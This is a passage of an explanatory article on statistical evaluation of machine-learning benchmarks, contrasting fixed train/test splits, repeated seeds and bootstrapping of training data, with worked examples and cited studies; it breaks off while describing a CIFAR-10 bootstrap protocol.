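# Bootstrapping the training data to estimate a distribution of benchmark scores

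## What a benchmark score estimates, and what the bootstrap does

A benchmark is a set of examples with known answers, plus a rule for scoring predictions against those answers. The score in a results table usually comes from one model, trained once and tested on one set of held-out examples. To bootstrap the training data, a researcher draws a new training set at random from the existing one, with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. The researcher then trains a model on the new set and scores it on the examples the draw left out. Repeating this dozens or hundreds of times gives a distribution of scores. Statisticians have bootstrapped classifiers since the late 1970s, and they still argue about what the spread of scores means.

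### One training set, one test set, one number

Most of the debate concerns supervised classification, in which a model learns from labelled examples to label new ones. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, describes the usual routine of shuffling the data, training a model on perhaps two thirds of it (more if the dataset is large), and counting the model's mistakes on the rest. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 emails marked as junk or not junk. She trains a model on 800 of them, and it mislabels 20 of the other 200. She then reports either an error of 10% or an accuracy of 90%.

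The 200 test emails have to be new to the model, because a model can memorise its training data. Its error on that data, the *apparent error*, is usually far too low. Makers of public benchmarks tend to split the data once and publish both parts, so that everybody trains and tests on the same examples. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the design of most machine-learning benchmarks. Papers often give the score to three or four decimal places without mentioning uncertainty, as Yuan and Zobel (2025) complain in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*.

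In the narrow sense, the 90% was produced by a *model*, a fixed function that takes in an email and outputs a label. The model was produced by a *training procedure*, which is everything that turns a dataset and some random numbers into a model. Most methods have hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that the researcher or a search program must choose before training. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) counts the search for good hyperparameters as part of the procedure, along with decisions about when to stop training and which saved version to keep, provided that all of it uses only training data. By this definition, two teams that train the same neural network but tune it differently have different procedures.

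A number called the *seed* determines the random choices in a training run. How much it matters depends on the method. Yuan and Zobel point out that logistic regression, a classic statistical classifier, gives practically the same model every time if the training set is fixed. For BERT, a neural network for text, the seed affects the initial weights, the order of the training examples and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Yuan and Zobel also cite earlier work in which researchers using a fixed seed reproduced a run exactly on one machine but could not do so on another.

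The 90% score could have been different with another seed, another 800 training emails or another 200 test emails. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore treat any benchmark result as one draw of a random variable. This leaves open which distribution the result is drawn from.

### The error of the model and the expected error of the procedure

Write S for a training set of n examples, r for the random choices in training, and f = A(S, r) for the model that procedure A makes from them. Let L be the loss on one prediction: 1 if the label is wrong, 0 if it is right. The *error of the model* is its average loss on new examples (x, y) from the same source:

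Err(f) = E[ L(f(x), y) ], averaging over new examples (x, y)

With this loss, Err(f) is simply the chance that f gets a new example wrong. The *expected error of the procedure* averages that quantity again, over all the training sets and random choices that might have occurred:

Err(A, n) = E[ Err(A(S, r)) ], averaging over training sets S of size n and random choices r

If five laboratories each collected 800 emails from the same source and used the same procedure to train a model, their models might have true errors of 8%, 9%, 9%, 11% and 13%. Each figure is the error of one model. Their average, 10%, approximates the expected error of the procedure, and would approach it as more laboratories were added.

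Which figure matters depends on how people will use it. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, imagines a company that builds instruments for classifying blood cells, all containing the same classifier. The company wants to know how often that classifier errs, not how often classifiers trained on other cells would have erred. The same is nearly always true when choosing a model to deploy.

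Readers of a paper that compares two methods, by contrast, will not use the paper's trained models. They will run the better method on their own data, so the result is useless to them if method A beat method B only because the 800 training emails happened to suit it. The same applies to Dietterich's other example, a mail program that learns each user's idea of junk from the messages that user flags. The company ships the learning procedure itself, which then runs on thousands of different training sets.

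Papers name these quantities so differently that readers can easily mistake one for the other. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, call them risk and expected risk, and use "generalization error" for both. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), "expected error" means the error of a single model.

### Bias and variance of an estimate

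Nobody can compute either quantity, since that would take unlimited new examples. A benchmark score is an estimate, and statisticians judge an estimate by how it would behave over many repetitions of the whole exercise. Its *bias* is the difference between its average value and the truth:

bias = E[estimate] − truth

Its *variance* measures how far single estimates scatter around their own average:

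variance = E[ (estimate − E[estimate])² ]

An estimate's average squared error is its squared bias plus its variance, so an estimate can be steady and still wrong. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new example the label of the most similar training example. When tested on its own training data, it matches each example to itself, so its apparent error is always 0% (barring duplicates with conflicting labels). As an estimate of the true error, this has zero variance and a bias as large as the true error.

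The held-out score, by contrast, is unbiased for a fixed model, but it varies from one test set to another. If the true error is p and there are m independent test examples, its variance is p(1 − p)/m. At 10% error, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 2.1 percentage points with 200 test emails and about 0.2 with 20,000.

The same score is also an unbiased estimate of the procedure's expected error with 800 training emails, but a noisier one, because it also varies with the random choice of training set and seed. If models vary as much as the five laboratories' did, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, the total standard deviation is roughly 2.8 points. The score would probably be slightly pessimistic for the procedure trained on all 1,000 emails, since more data usually helps.

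Some methods use the same examples for both training and testing in different rounds. Cross-validation, which rotates the examples through the test set, is one of them. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that in ordinary linear regression its estimate does not describe the particular model that was fitted. The error of the fitted model depends on its coefficients, whereas the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the observed and fitted values. In the standard linear model with fixed inputs, coefficients and residuals are statistically independent. The estimate therefore carries no information about whether this fit is better or worse than usual, and on average it is closer to the procedure's expected error than to the error of this fit. Bates and colleagues extend the result to bootstrap estimates.

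That theorem covers one simple kind of model. In simulations with classifiers, Efron and Tibshirani (1997) found in *Improvements on Cross-Validation* that none of the estimates they compared, including bootstrap ones, tracked the error of the individual model well from one dataset to the next. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues argue that the expected error and the individual model's error are often so close that the difference is negligible, but that it can be substantial for flexible methods such as random forests with many input features. A company with no spare test data can still use the expected error as a stand-in for its own model's error, as long as it knows it is making that substitution.

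### Redrawing from the sample

If new datasets were easy to collect, one could measure how much a score varies by collecting a hundred of them and computing the score for each. The bootstrap imitates this with a single dataset. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, described the procedure, which treats the sample as if it were the population, with probability 1/n on each of its n items. One draws n items at random with replacement, computes the statistic of interest on the redrawn sample, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results serves as an approximation to the spread that fresh samples from the real population would show.

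Efron's simplest example was the mean of zeros and ones, which is also what accuracy is. Say a model answers five test items and gets items 1, 2 and 4 right, for a mean of 0.6. Three redraws might look like this:

| | Items drawn | Outcomes | Mean | Items left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.6 | none |
| Redraw A | 2, 5, 2, 1, 4 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 3 |
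| Redraw B | 3, 3, 5, 1, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.2 | 2, 4 |
| Redraw C | 4, 1, 5, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.6 | 2 |

The bootstrap has to draw with replacement. Otherwise, five draws from five items would return the same five items every time, and the mean would never change. Over all possible redraws, the mean has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 / 5 = 0.048, or a standard deviation of about 0.22. This is the textbook formula for a proportion, so here the bootstrap only confirms a result that could be calculated by hand.

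The bootstrap is useful for statistics whose standard errors have no convenient formula. In *A Leisurely Look at the Bootstrap, the Jackknife, and Cross-Validation*, Efron and Gong (1983) reported a correlation of 0.776 between the average admission-test scores and average college grades of entering classes at 15 American law schools. They redrew 15 schools with replacement 1,000 times, recomputed the correlation each time, and got a standard deviation of 0.127. The same procedure works whether the statistic is a correlation or the output of a long program, and Efron's 1979 paper had already applied it to the error rate of a classifier.

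More redraws do not add data. In a simulation with samples of 14 pairs, Efron and Gong found that 128 and 512 redraws both gave an average standard error of 0.206 for the correlation, against a true value of 0.218. The quality of the approximation depends on how closely the sample resembles the population. If the model in the table had answered all five items correctly, every redraw would have had a mean of 1.0 and the spread across redraws would have been zero, but five items are too few to conclude that the model is perfect.

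### Why a bootstrap sample holds 63.2% of the examples

A bootstrap sample has as many items as the original, but repeats take up some of the places. To find how many distinct examples it holds, follow one of them. A single draw misses it with probability 1 − 1/n. The n draws are independent, so all of them miss it with probability

(1 − 1/n)^n

The probability that a bootstrap sample of n draws omits a given example is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. Its logarithm is n × ln(1 − 1/n), which tends to −1 as n grows because ln(1 − 1/n) is approximately −1/n. The probability therefore tends to 1/e, or about 0.368. It is the same for every example, so for large n a bootstrap sample leaves out about 36.8% of the examples on average and contains the other 63.2% at least once.

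The chance of being left out converges quickly, from 0.8^5, or 0.328, with five items to 0.366 with 100. A bootstrap sample drawn from 10,000 training examples contains about 6,320 distinct ones, and repeats fill the remaining places. The 3,680 or so left out are the *out-of-bag* examples. They can serve as a test set for a model trained on that sample, because the sample doesn't contain them.

### Resampling test items and resampling training data

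"We bootstrapped the score" can mean two very different operations. In a *test-set bootstrap*, the researcher keeps the trained model fixed, records which test items it got right, and resamples those results with replacement, as in the five-item table. Yuan and Zobel did this 100 times for each of their models. For BERT on a sentiment task with 969 test items, the accuracy was 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.005. The computation takes moments and estimates the uncertainty about that one trained model's error.

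In a *training-data bootstrap*, the researcher resamples the training examples and trains a new model on each sample. Bouthillier and colleagues did this 200 times for each task and scored each model on examples outside its bootstrap sample. The statistic they recomputed was the result of training and testing together. Each round roughly imitates another laboratory collecting its own emails, so the scores are evidence about the expected error of the procedure.

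A random forest, which combines many decision trees, also draws a bootstrap sample for each tree, but these samples are part of the training procedure and are not used for evaluation.

Researchers choose among four ways to get a benchmark score. They can train one model on a fixed training set and test it on a fixed test set. They can keep that split and repeat the training run with different seeds. They can split the data into training and test parts many times without replacement, which is better known as cross-validation. Or they can use the training-data bootstrap, drawing each training set with replacement and testing on the out-of-bag examples, which are those not drawn.

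## The case for keeping one fixed train/test split

Keeping the published split fixed takes the least compute of any way to get a benchmark score. Defenders of this design disagree about whether one training run is enough. Some want to evaluate a particular trained model, so they train once and compute an error bar from the test items. Others train several times with different seeds, because the same procedure can produce both good and bad models from the same data.

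### An error bar from the test items

A company about to deploy a model cares only about Err(f), the error of that one model. If the test items are a random sample, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin. With a measured accuracy of p on m items, the standard error is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / m )

A model that gets 90% of 1,000 items right has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) = 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, from 88.1% to 91.9%. Because the number of items is under the square root, halving the interval takes four times as many items. Narrowing it to half a percentage point either way takes about 13,800 items.

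*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) reports standard errors of this kind beside its benchmark scores. One of its language models, with 300 million parameters, answered 68.1% of SciQ's 1,000 science questions correctly, with a standard error of 1.47 points.

The formula holds only if the model's errors on different items are independent. Bouthillier and colleagues point out that correlated errors make the distribution wider. Suppose 1,000 questions come in 100 groups of ten, each about a single passage, and a model gets each group either all right or all wrong. The model has in effect answered 100 questions, so its standard error at 90% accuracy is 3 points.

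Accuracy has a simple formula because it is an average, but many benchmarks use other metrics. Precision is the share of items a model assigns to a class that belong there, recall is the share of the class that the model finds, and F1 combines the two. For these, researchers can use the test-set bootstrap, recomputing the metric on each redraw and taking the standard deviation or the middle 95% of the results. Two metrics for the same model can differ greatly in reliability. On a fake-news task with 1,267 test items, Yuan and Zobel found that a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model, had a bootstrap standard deviation of 0.017 for accuracy and 0.067 for precision.

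A tutorial exercise by Howard, Qi and Silva (2026), in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, shows that bootstrapping cannot correct for an unrepresentative sample. From 500 draws out of a normal distribution with a mean of 1.4, the bootstrap gave an estimate of 1.27 with a standard error of 0.085. The standard error was close to the correct value of 0.089, but the estimate was low because the sample happened to be low. Howard, Qi and Silva also warn against bootstrapping test items that were used in choosing the model's design or settings.

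Comparing two models takes one more step, because they answer the same items. Suppose model A gets 900 of 1,000 right and model B gets 910. If the two scores were independent, the one-point difference would have a standard error of 1.3 points, and B's lead would look like noise. But hard items tend to be hard for both models. Let b be the number of items that only B gets right and c the number that only A gets right. The standard error of the difference is

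SE = √( b + c − (b − c)²/m ) / m

If models A and B are scored on the same 1,000 test examples, and B alone is right on 15 while A alone is right on 5, B leads by one point with a standard error of 0.45 points, so its lead is more than two standard errors. If those counts are 55 and 45, the lead is still one point, but its standard error is 1.0 points. McNemar's test uses the same two counts. For 15 and 5, it gives a p-value of about 4%, the chance that 20 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly.

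The bootstrap can compare two models on a fixed test set using any metric. In each round, the researcher draws one set of items from the test set, scores both models on it and records the difference. The result applies to these two trained models, and running either training procedure again might reverse it.

### Equal terms, little compute, and models behind an API

Researchers usually fix the split to make comparisons fair. If method A trained on a more favorable sample than method B, the difference in their scores would partly reflect the difference in data. A published split also lets a researcher compare a new method with scores from ten years ago without rerunning anyone's code, and run a paired test if the earlier predictions are available.

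Bouthillier and colleagues accept the principle of comparing algorithms on the same examples, but they object that the comparison should really be about the distribution those examples were sampled from, and any one test set gives limited information about it. A fair comparison also doesn't strictly require a single split, because a team running two methods can test both on the same twenty random splits as easily as on one. A single split helps most when comparing results between teams, because a newcomer with twenty new splits would have to retrain every older method on all of them.

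Cost is a simpler matter. A test-set bootstrap adds no training at all, whereas bootstrapping the training data 200 times means training 200 models.

A fixed split is sometimes the only option. A company that sells access to a language model through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns the model's answer, does not normally share the training data or the means to repeat the training, so customers can only send the model test items. Bouthillier and colleagues, who otherwise argue for resampling the data, concede that their framework does not apply to models bought through an API or entered in a competition, where only the test data can vary. If the model picks its words at random, customers can also measure that variation by asking the same questions again. Customers lose little by being unable to retrain the model, since they will use that same model.

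### Training again with other seeds

The error bar from the test items can be far too narrow for readers who plan to train their own models. Yuan and Zobel bootstrapped a BERT model from a single training run, which had an accuracy of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.005. When they trained BERT 100 times on the same data with different seeds, the average accuracy was 0.88 and the standard deviation was 0.065. The narrow error bar was reasonable for that one model, but anyone training their own BERT would probably have got an accuracy below 0.96.

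The remedy within a fixed split is to keep the training set, the test set and the hyperparameters, train k times with k different seeds, and report the mean and standard deviation of the scores. The mean then estimates

E[ Err(A(S, r)) ], averaging over the random choices r while S stays the same

which is the average error of the procedure on one particular training set. If the scores have a standard deviation s, the mean has a standard error of s/√k with respect to the seeds. Extra seeds do nothing about test-sampling noise, because every run faces the same test items.

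Yuan and Zobel trace the convention of running several seeds to papers such as *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, a 2017 paper by Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych on neural networks that label the words in a sentence. They complain, though, that many recent papers report only the average and not the spread.

In their own experiments, scores often varied widely. They trained five kinds of transformer, the type of neural network behind BERT and today's language models, on up to three tasks each. In 9 of the 11 combinations, the standard deviation of F1 across seeds was above 0.075. Researchers in the field have offered gains of less than 0.02 as evidence of improvement. The model T5 was an exception. On a task of yes/no questions, its accuracy varied by 0.016 across seeds and by 0.012 across bootstrapped test sets.

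Some of this spread seems to come from runs that failed. On the same yes/no task, the BART model that Yuan and Zobel bootstrapped had an accuracy of 0.60 and a recall of 0.51. A model that always answered yes would do about as well, since 59% of the correct answers are yes. Yet BART averaged 0.70 over 100 seeds, so some of the other runs must have scored much higher. Yuan and Zobel gave their transformers common settings and did not tune each one, and careful tuning might prevent many such failures.

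Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, met a similar failure with much larger models. They fine-tuned open language models to reason in Greek, saw almost no change in accuracy, and built five more training corpora to fix the problem. Only after that, they retrained one configuration, based on Alibaba's 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, changing only the seed, which determined the initial values of some of the newly added weights and the order of the training data. The test stayed the same, and the models always chose the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so answering added no deliberate randomness.

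The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate the sampling error of a 1,000-item test at plus or minus 3.4 points and describe the variation from training as roughly twice as large. They seem to be comparing the full range of the runs with half the width of an interval. If the 3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard deviation from sampling is about 1.7, and the standard deviation across runs is closer to 2.5 times as large.

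Three runs are too few to determine the ratio. By the paper's calculation, the true run-to-run standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points, though even the lower figure is above 1.7. The estimate also covers only one model and one configuration. Almost all of the spread comes from a single bad run, in which the model left out the requested answer line on 41% of the items, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. That run scored 35.6 on logic questions, while the others scored 56.2 and 54.0.

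The paper also gives a formula for how many runs a comparison needs. If runs vary with a standard deviation σ, then a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% level takes about

k = 2 × ( (1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ )²

runs for each recipe. With σ at 4.4 points, a 6.3-point difference takes about 11 runs per recipe and a 3.2-point difference about 40. Kirouane and Petrocheilos could afford neither, and they gave up five conclusions that they had already written down. One accuracy effect survived, a 6.9-point difference between two ways of training, because they had estimated it across 15 separately trained models.

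In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) had enough compute for a much larger test. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the standard score for image generators. A researcher generates 50,000 images with the model, runs them and a set of real images through an older image-recognition network called Inception, and measures the distance between the two distributions of network outputs. A lower FID is better. Each generated image starts from random noise, so a fixed model gets a slightly different FID every time, much as a fixed classifier gets a different accuracy on every test set.

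Dufour and colleagues trained the same generator 25 times on ImageNet with the same recipe, and scored each model ten times on fresh images. The standard deviation of a single model's ten scores averaged 0.137. The standard deviation of the 25 models' mean scores was 0.438, which is 3.2 times as large. The best single score was 33.59 and the worst was 35.69.

With those figures, ten FID scores from one model estimate the recipe's average FID with a standard error of about 0.44. One score from each of ten models would reduce that to about 0.15 but require ten times as much training. Error bars in image generation papers usually come from rescoring one model, so they cover only the smaller source of variation.

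The study also measured the sources of training randomness separately. The standard deviation was 0.336 when only the noise that this training method adds at every step changed, 0.294 when only the initial weights changed, and 0.221 when only the order of the data changed. If these sources were independent, their combined standard deviation would be about 0.50, more than the 0.438 that the researchers saw when they changed everything together. So the sources overlap, and measuring them one at a time doesn't give the total. In 24 reruns with all of these choices fixed, only tiny numerical differences between parallel processors remained, and the standard deviation fell to 0.047.

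The spread stayed at roughly 1% to 2% of the score even with larger models and longer training. Dufour and colleagues advise readers to treat any FID gap below about 1.3% as inconclusive, and authors to report an error bar over several training seeds.

Seed noise can also be small. Kim and colleagues trained their 300-million-parameter model on the same 200 million tokens, five times in each of three conditions, and measured its loss (how badly it predicts the next token) on a fixed validation text. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the order changed. Five runs per condition are too few to tell these figures apart, but all are small compared with the effects in the paper. Kim and colleagues estimated that the loss would approach 3.43 for ever-larger single models and 3.34 for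 the averaged predictions of ever more 300-million-parameter models. Repeating the single-model estimates with three seeds changed them by at most 0.02.

The choice of metric probably explains part of the contrast with the Greek experiment. Kim and colleagues averaged a graded score over four million tokens, whereas Kirouane and Petrocheilos counted right and wrong answers to 1,000 questions, some of which the model failed to answer in the required form. The amount of training data may also matter. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), a paper on neural networks that estimate their own uncertainty, points out that a method's performance can follow a regular trend with scale even when the variance of its score does not. Researchers therefore have to measure the spread in their own setting before deciding how many seeds are enough.

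### Rankings that changed on other splits

Running more random seeds does not change the training or test data. In *We Need to Talk about Standard Splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) examined what happens to a ranking when the data change. They used nine part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word as a noun, verb and so on, published between 2000 and 2018. Each tagger's developers had claimed the best result so far on a widely used standard split of the Wall Street Journal section of the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-annotated English.

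Gorman and Bedrick reproduced the published results on the standard split. They then compared the taggers on random splits of the same text (20 splits, according to *Penn-Helsinki Parsed Corpus of Early Modern English* (2021)) and could not reliably reproduce some of the rankings. They concluded that researchers should use random splits to evaluate systems.

Small gaps between the taggers are one possible explanation. If two of them differ by less than the noise in the test set, their order will change from one test set to the next, and a paired test on the standard split would have indicated this risk. Gorman and Bedrick complain that few researchers run such tests. On this reading, their result supports reporting error bars and does little to weaken the case for a fixed split.

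Selection bias is a harder objection to answer. Authors are more likely to publish a tagger that comes first on the standard split, and some will have come first partly by luck. Suppose 100 teams enter equally good models with a true accuracy of 90% and independent errors. On 1,000 items, the winner would on average score about 92.4%. Bouthillier and colleagues make the same point about competitions with hundreds of contestants, where a slightly different test set might have changed the ranking. The bias is worse if teams adjust their designs after seeing test scores, because the items are then no longer properly held out. A binomial standard error doesn't account for either effect, and running more seeds doesn't help, because the luck is tied to particular test items.

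*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020), by Søgaard and colleagues, is the main reply to Gorman and Bedrick. It accepts that a whole field can overfit to a standard split but rejects random splits as the solution. Across a varied set of language tasks, Søgaard and colleagues found that random splits consistently overestimate how well systems do on new data, and that standard splits give slightly better estimates. Many standard splits follow the order in which the texts appeared, so the test texts differ a little from the training texts, as future texts will. A random split removes this difference by mixing earlier and later texts. Søgaard and colleagues would rather collect more diverse data or, failing that, split the data adversarially, making the test part deliberately unlike the training part.

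This is a modest defence of the standard split, which comes out only slightly ahead. It also concerns the scores more directly than the ranking of the systems, since a bias that raised every score equally would not change the ranking. Søgaard and colleagues nevertheless say that their results refute the idea of estimating the difference between two systems from random splits. Later evidence from speech recognition supports random splits. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) cites a 2023 comparison in which they gave a fuller picture of what a model design could do than adversarial splits did.

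A researcher can also redraw the split without assigning files purely at random. The *Penn-Helsinki* paper uses 448 annotated files from only 232 historical texts, so a random split would often have put parts of one text in both the training and test sets. The paper instead uses eight different splits, each of which keeps all the files from one text together. This removes one cause of inflated scores, but it doesn't make old texts resemble future ones.

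Redrawing the data requires no more training than changing the seed if the researcher already plans to train several models. Bouthillier and colleagues found that, for the same number of runs, new data splits improved the estimate more than new initial weights did.

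## The case for bootstrapping the training data

If only the seed changes between training runs, every run uses the same training examples and test items. The training-data bootstrap gives each run its own training set, test set and seed. The method is most appealing when data are scarce, because every example can be used for training in some runs and for testing in others. Small datasets are common, and Eve and colleagues found that more than half of the most-used fifth of datasets on OpenML, a public repository, have fewer than 1,000 examples.

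### The algorithm

The researcher starts with a dataset of n examples, a training procedure and a number of replicates, B. Each replicate has five steps:

1. Draw n examples at random with replacement. These are the training set.
2. Set aside the out-of-bag examples as the test set.
3. Choose the hyperparameters, the stopping time and everything else that needs choosing, using the training set only.
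4. Train the model with those settings and a fresh seed.
5. Score the model on the out-of-bag examples and record the score.

After B replicates the researcher has B scores, and can report their mean, their standard deviation or a plot of the whole distribution.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong because a bootstrap sample contains repeats. Suppose a researcher draws a bootstrap sample of 1,000 from 1,000 examples, then randomly assigns 800 of the draws to training and 200 to validation, which is used to compare candidate settings. Each validation example has a probability of 1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^800, or 55%, of also appearing in the training portion. The validation score would therefore favour settings that memorise the training data. For instance, a nearest-neighbour classifier would seem to do best when it uses only the single closest example.

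Hothorn, Leisch and colleagues (2005), in *The Design and Analysis of Benchmark Experiments*, met this problem when they cross-validated within bootstrap samples, and deleted from each validation part every example that also appeared in the matching training part. The same precaution works for tuning, though in the example above it leaves only about 90 of the 200 validation places. A researcher can also keep all copies of an example on the same side of the split, or take the validation examples from outside the bootstrap sample, which makes the test set smaller.

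To see the sizes involved, take 1,000 labelled emails and 50 replicates. Each bootstrap sample holds about 632 distinct emails and leaves about 368 for testing. The exact number varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of about 10. If the model's accuracy is 85%, test sampling alone gives each score a standard deviation of

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 368) = 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points

The 50 models also differ because they were trained on different emails with different seeds. If their true accuracies had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, and 95% of the scores would fall between roughly 80% and 90%. The mean score would probably slightly underestimate the accuracy of a model trained on all 1,000 emails, because each of the 50 was trained on only about 632 of them.

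Across the 50 replicates, the models make about 18,400 test predictions, and each email is used for testing about 18 times. With a single 800/200 split, 800 emails would never be used for testing. But the 18,400 predictions provide far less information than predictions on 18,400 different emails would, because they all concern the same 1,000 emails.

### Averaging by replicate or by example

The obvious summary is the average of the B scores, but there is another way to average the same predictions. Take three replicates on a dataset of five examples. The first leaves out example 3 and labels it correctly. The second leaves out examples 2 and 4 and gets only example 2 wrong. The third leaves out example 2 and gets it wrong again. The error rates of the three replicates are 0%, 50% and 100%, so averaging by replicate gives 50%. Averaging by example gives a different answer. Example 2 has an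 error rate of 100% and examples 3 and 4 have 0%, for an average of 33%. (Examples 1 and 5 never served as test items. With 50 replicates, the chance of that happening to any given example is about one in ten billion.)

The average by example is the *leave-one-out bootstrap*, which Efron and Tibshirani define as

(1/n) × Σ over examples i of ( wrong predictions for i / replicates that left out i )

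An earlier version, which Efron published in 1983, pooled all the out-of-bag predictions and calculated the share that were wrong. The two versions agree as the number of replicates grows, and Efron and Tibshirani got nearly the same results from both.

The leave-one-out bootstrap is named after leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains n models, each on all the examples but one, and tests each model on the example it missed. In cross-validation, every example contributes either a 0 or a 1, and a small change in the data can flip it. In the bootstrap, each example contributes the fraction of models trained without it that get it wrong, such as 7 out of 18, which changes more gradually. Efron and Tibshirani call this smoothing. In their 24 experiments with classifiers, on training sets of 14 to 100 examples, the bootstrap estimate always had the smaller standard deviation, with a median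 ratio of 0.79. Cutting the standard deviation that much would otherwise take about 60% more training data. The bootstrap also tended to estimate a higher error, by 7% in the median experiment. Efron and Tibshirani expected smoothing to help little with a continuous measure such as squared error, because it has no sudden flips.

With 50 bootstrap replicates, the random draws contributed a standard deviation of about 0.02 to the estimated error rate, while the choice of the original dataset contributed about 0.10. Using infinitely many replicates would have reduced the overall standard deviation only from 0.100 to 0.098.

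That check applies to the average. Estimating the distribution requires keeping the score from each replicate and may require more replicates. Fifty roughly normal scores determine the standard deviation to within about 10%, but only about one of them falls in the lowest 2.5%. Hothorn and colleagues drew 250 bootstrap samples for each dataset, and Bouthillier and colleagues drew 200 for each task.

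### From Breiman's forests to a distribution of scores

Leo Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001) evaluates a forest using the training examples left out of each tree's bootstrap sample. For each training example, only the trees trained without it vote on its label, and the error rate of those votes is the *out-of-bag estimate* for the forest. In experiments Breiman reported in 1996, this estimate was as accurate as one from a separate test set the same size as the training set, so he concluded that there was no need to set a test set aside.

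The votes measure the error of the whole forest. Breiman also scored each tree separately on the examples left out of its bootstrap sample and averaged the results, which is the training-data bootstrap with a single tree as the model. On a dataset of 214 glass samples, the average tree had an error of 36.9%, while the forest's error on separate test data was 20.6%. The two calculations use the same bootstrap samples but measure different errors. To bootstrap the forest as a training procedure, a researcher has to draw a sample, grow an entire forest on it, score the forest on the examples left out of that sample, and repeat.

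Hothorn and colleagues extended out-of-bag testing from forests to any learning method, and explained why a researcher might want many scores instead of one good average. Each score is one draw from a distribution that depends on the method and the source of the data, so comparing two methods means comparing two distributions. If researchers had many fresh training sets, they could train both methods on each and apply any standard statistical test to the two sets of scores.

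When only one dataset is available, Hothorn and colleagues draw 250 bootstrap samples from it. Given the dataset, these samples are independent of one another, unlike the folds in k-fold cross-validation, where the training part of one fold contains the test part of another. Standard tests assume independence, so other statisticians had been deriving special corrections for cross-validation. Hothorn and colleagues argue that researchers who draw independent samples don't need these corrections.

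Hothorn and colleagues acknowledge two limits. The out-of-bag test sets overlap, so the scores are not quite independent, although the correlation disappears as the dataset grows. The more serious limit is that the inference is conditional on the one dataset. A tiny p-value after 250 replicates means that method A reliably beats method B on resamples of these particular examples, which may favour A by chance. Adding replicates makes ever smaller differences significant without adding any data, so they advise researchers to judge separately whether a difference is large enough to matter.

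The approach was tested on simulated data, where the better method was known. One simulation tested whether a quadratic model predicted better than a straight line when the true relationship was a line with a slight curve. It compared two ways of using 300 examples. The first kept 150 as a fixed test set and drew bootstrap training sets from the other 150. The second bootstrapped all 300 and tested on the out-of-bag examples. When the curve was large enough for the quadratic model to be better, the design with the fixed test set detected this in 83% of 5,000 simulated datasets and the full bootstrap in 97%. With no curve, the quadratic model was worse, and a test at the 5% level wrongly favoured it 7.2% of the time with the fixed test set and 5.9% with the full bootstrap.

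A second simulation compared a decision tree with a linear classifier on 400 examples. In one setting where the tree was truly better, the fixed test set led to the wrong verdict in 24% of the datasets and the full bootstrap in 9%. With only 200 examples, the bootstrap was also wrong 24% of the time. Bootstrapping made better use of the data than a fixed test set, but it exceeded its nominal 5% error rate when judging which method is better on data from the source, which is the question researchers usually care about.

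Hothorn and colleagues concluded that setting aside a test set is unwise. They proposed that competition organisers publish a fixed list of bootstrap samples as the benchmark. This would keep much of the fairness and convenience of a single published split, because every team would train and test on the same draws and could publish its score on each one.

They also applied the method to three real datasets. On Ionosphere, which has 351 examples in two classes, they compared a support vector machine with two classifiers that combine trees, random forests and bundling. They retuned the support vector machine on each of the 250 bootstrap samples, and it outperformed the other two. Bundling did slightly better than random forests on the out-of-bag scores, with a p-value of 0.008, but the p-value was 0.063 when they scored the same samples by cross-validation within each sample.

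Many of the distributions were skewed, so Hothorn and colleagues advise against tests that assume a normal distribution. They used a permutation test, which shuffles the method labels within each replicate many times and counts how often the methods' scores then differ by at least as much as they did before shuffling.

### Bootstrapping image and text benchmarks

The methods in that study were small enough to train hundreds of times on an ordinary computer. Bouthillier and colleagues applied the same approach to neural networks on five tasks: classifying small photographs, marking the objects in larger ones, two language tasks with BERT, and predicting how strongly fragments of protein bind to a molecule of the immune system. They preferred the bootstrap to cross-validation because a researcher can draw any number of bootstrap samples of any size, whereas the number of folds in k-fold cross-validation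 determines the size of the training sets. They also argued that cross-validation underestimates the variance because its rounds are correlated.

They applied the protocol to CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten equal classes, with an official split into training and test sets. They merged the two sets, which gave them 6,000 images per class. For each replicate, they drew 4,000 training images, 1,000 validation images and 1,000 test images from each class, with replacement. They made sure that no image landed in more than one of the three sets, so tuning on the validation images never used repeats of training images.

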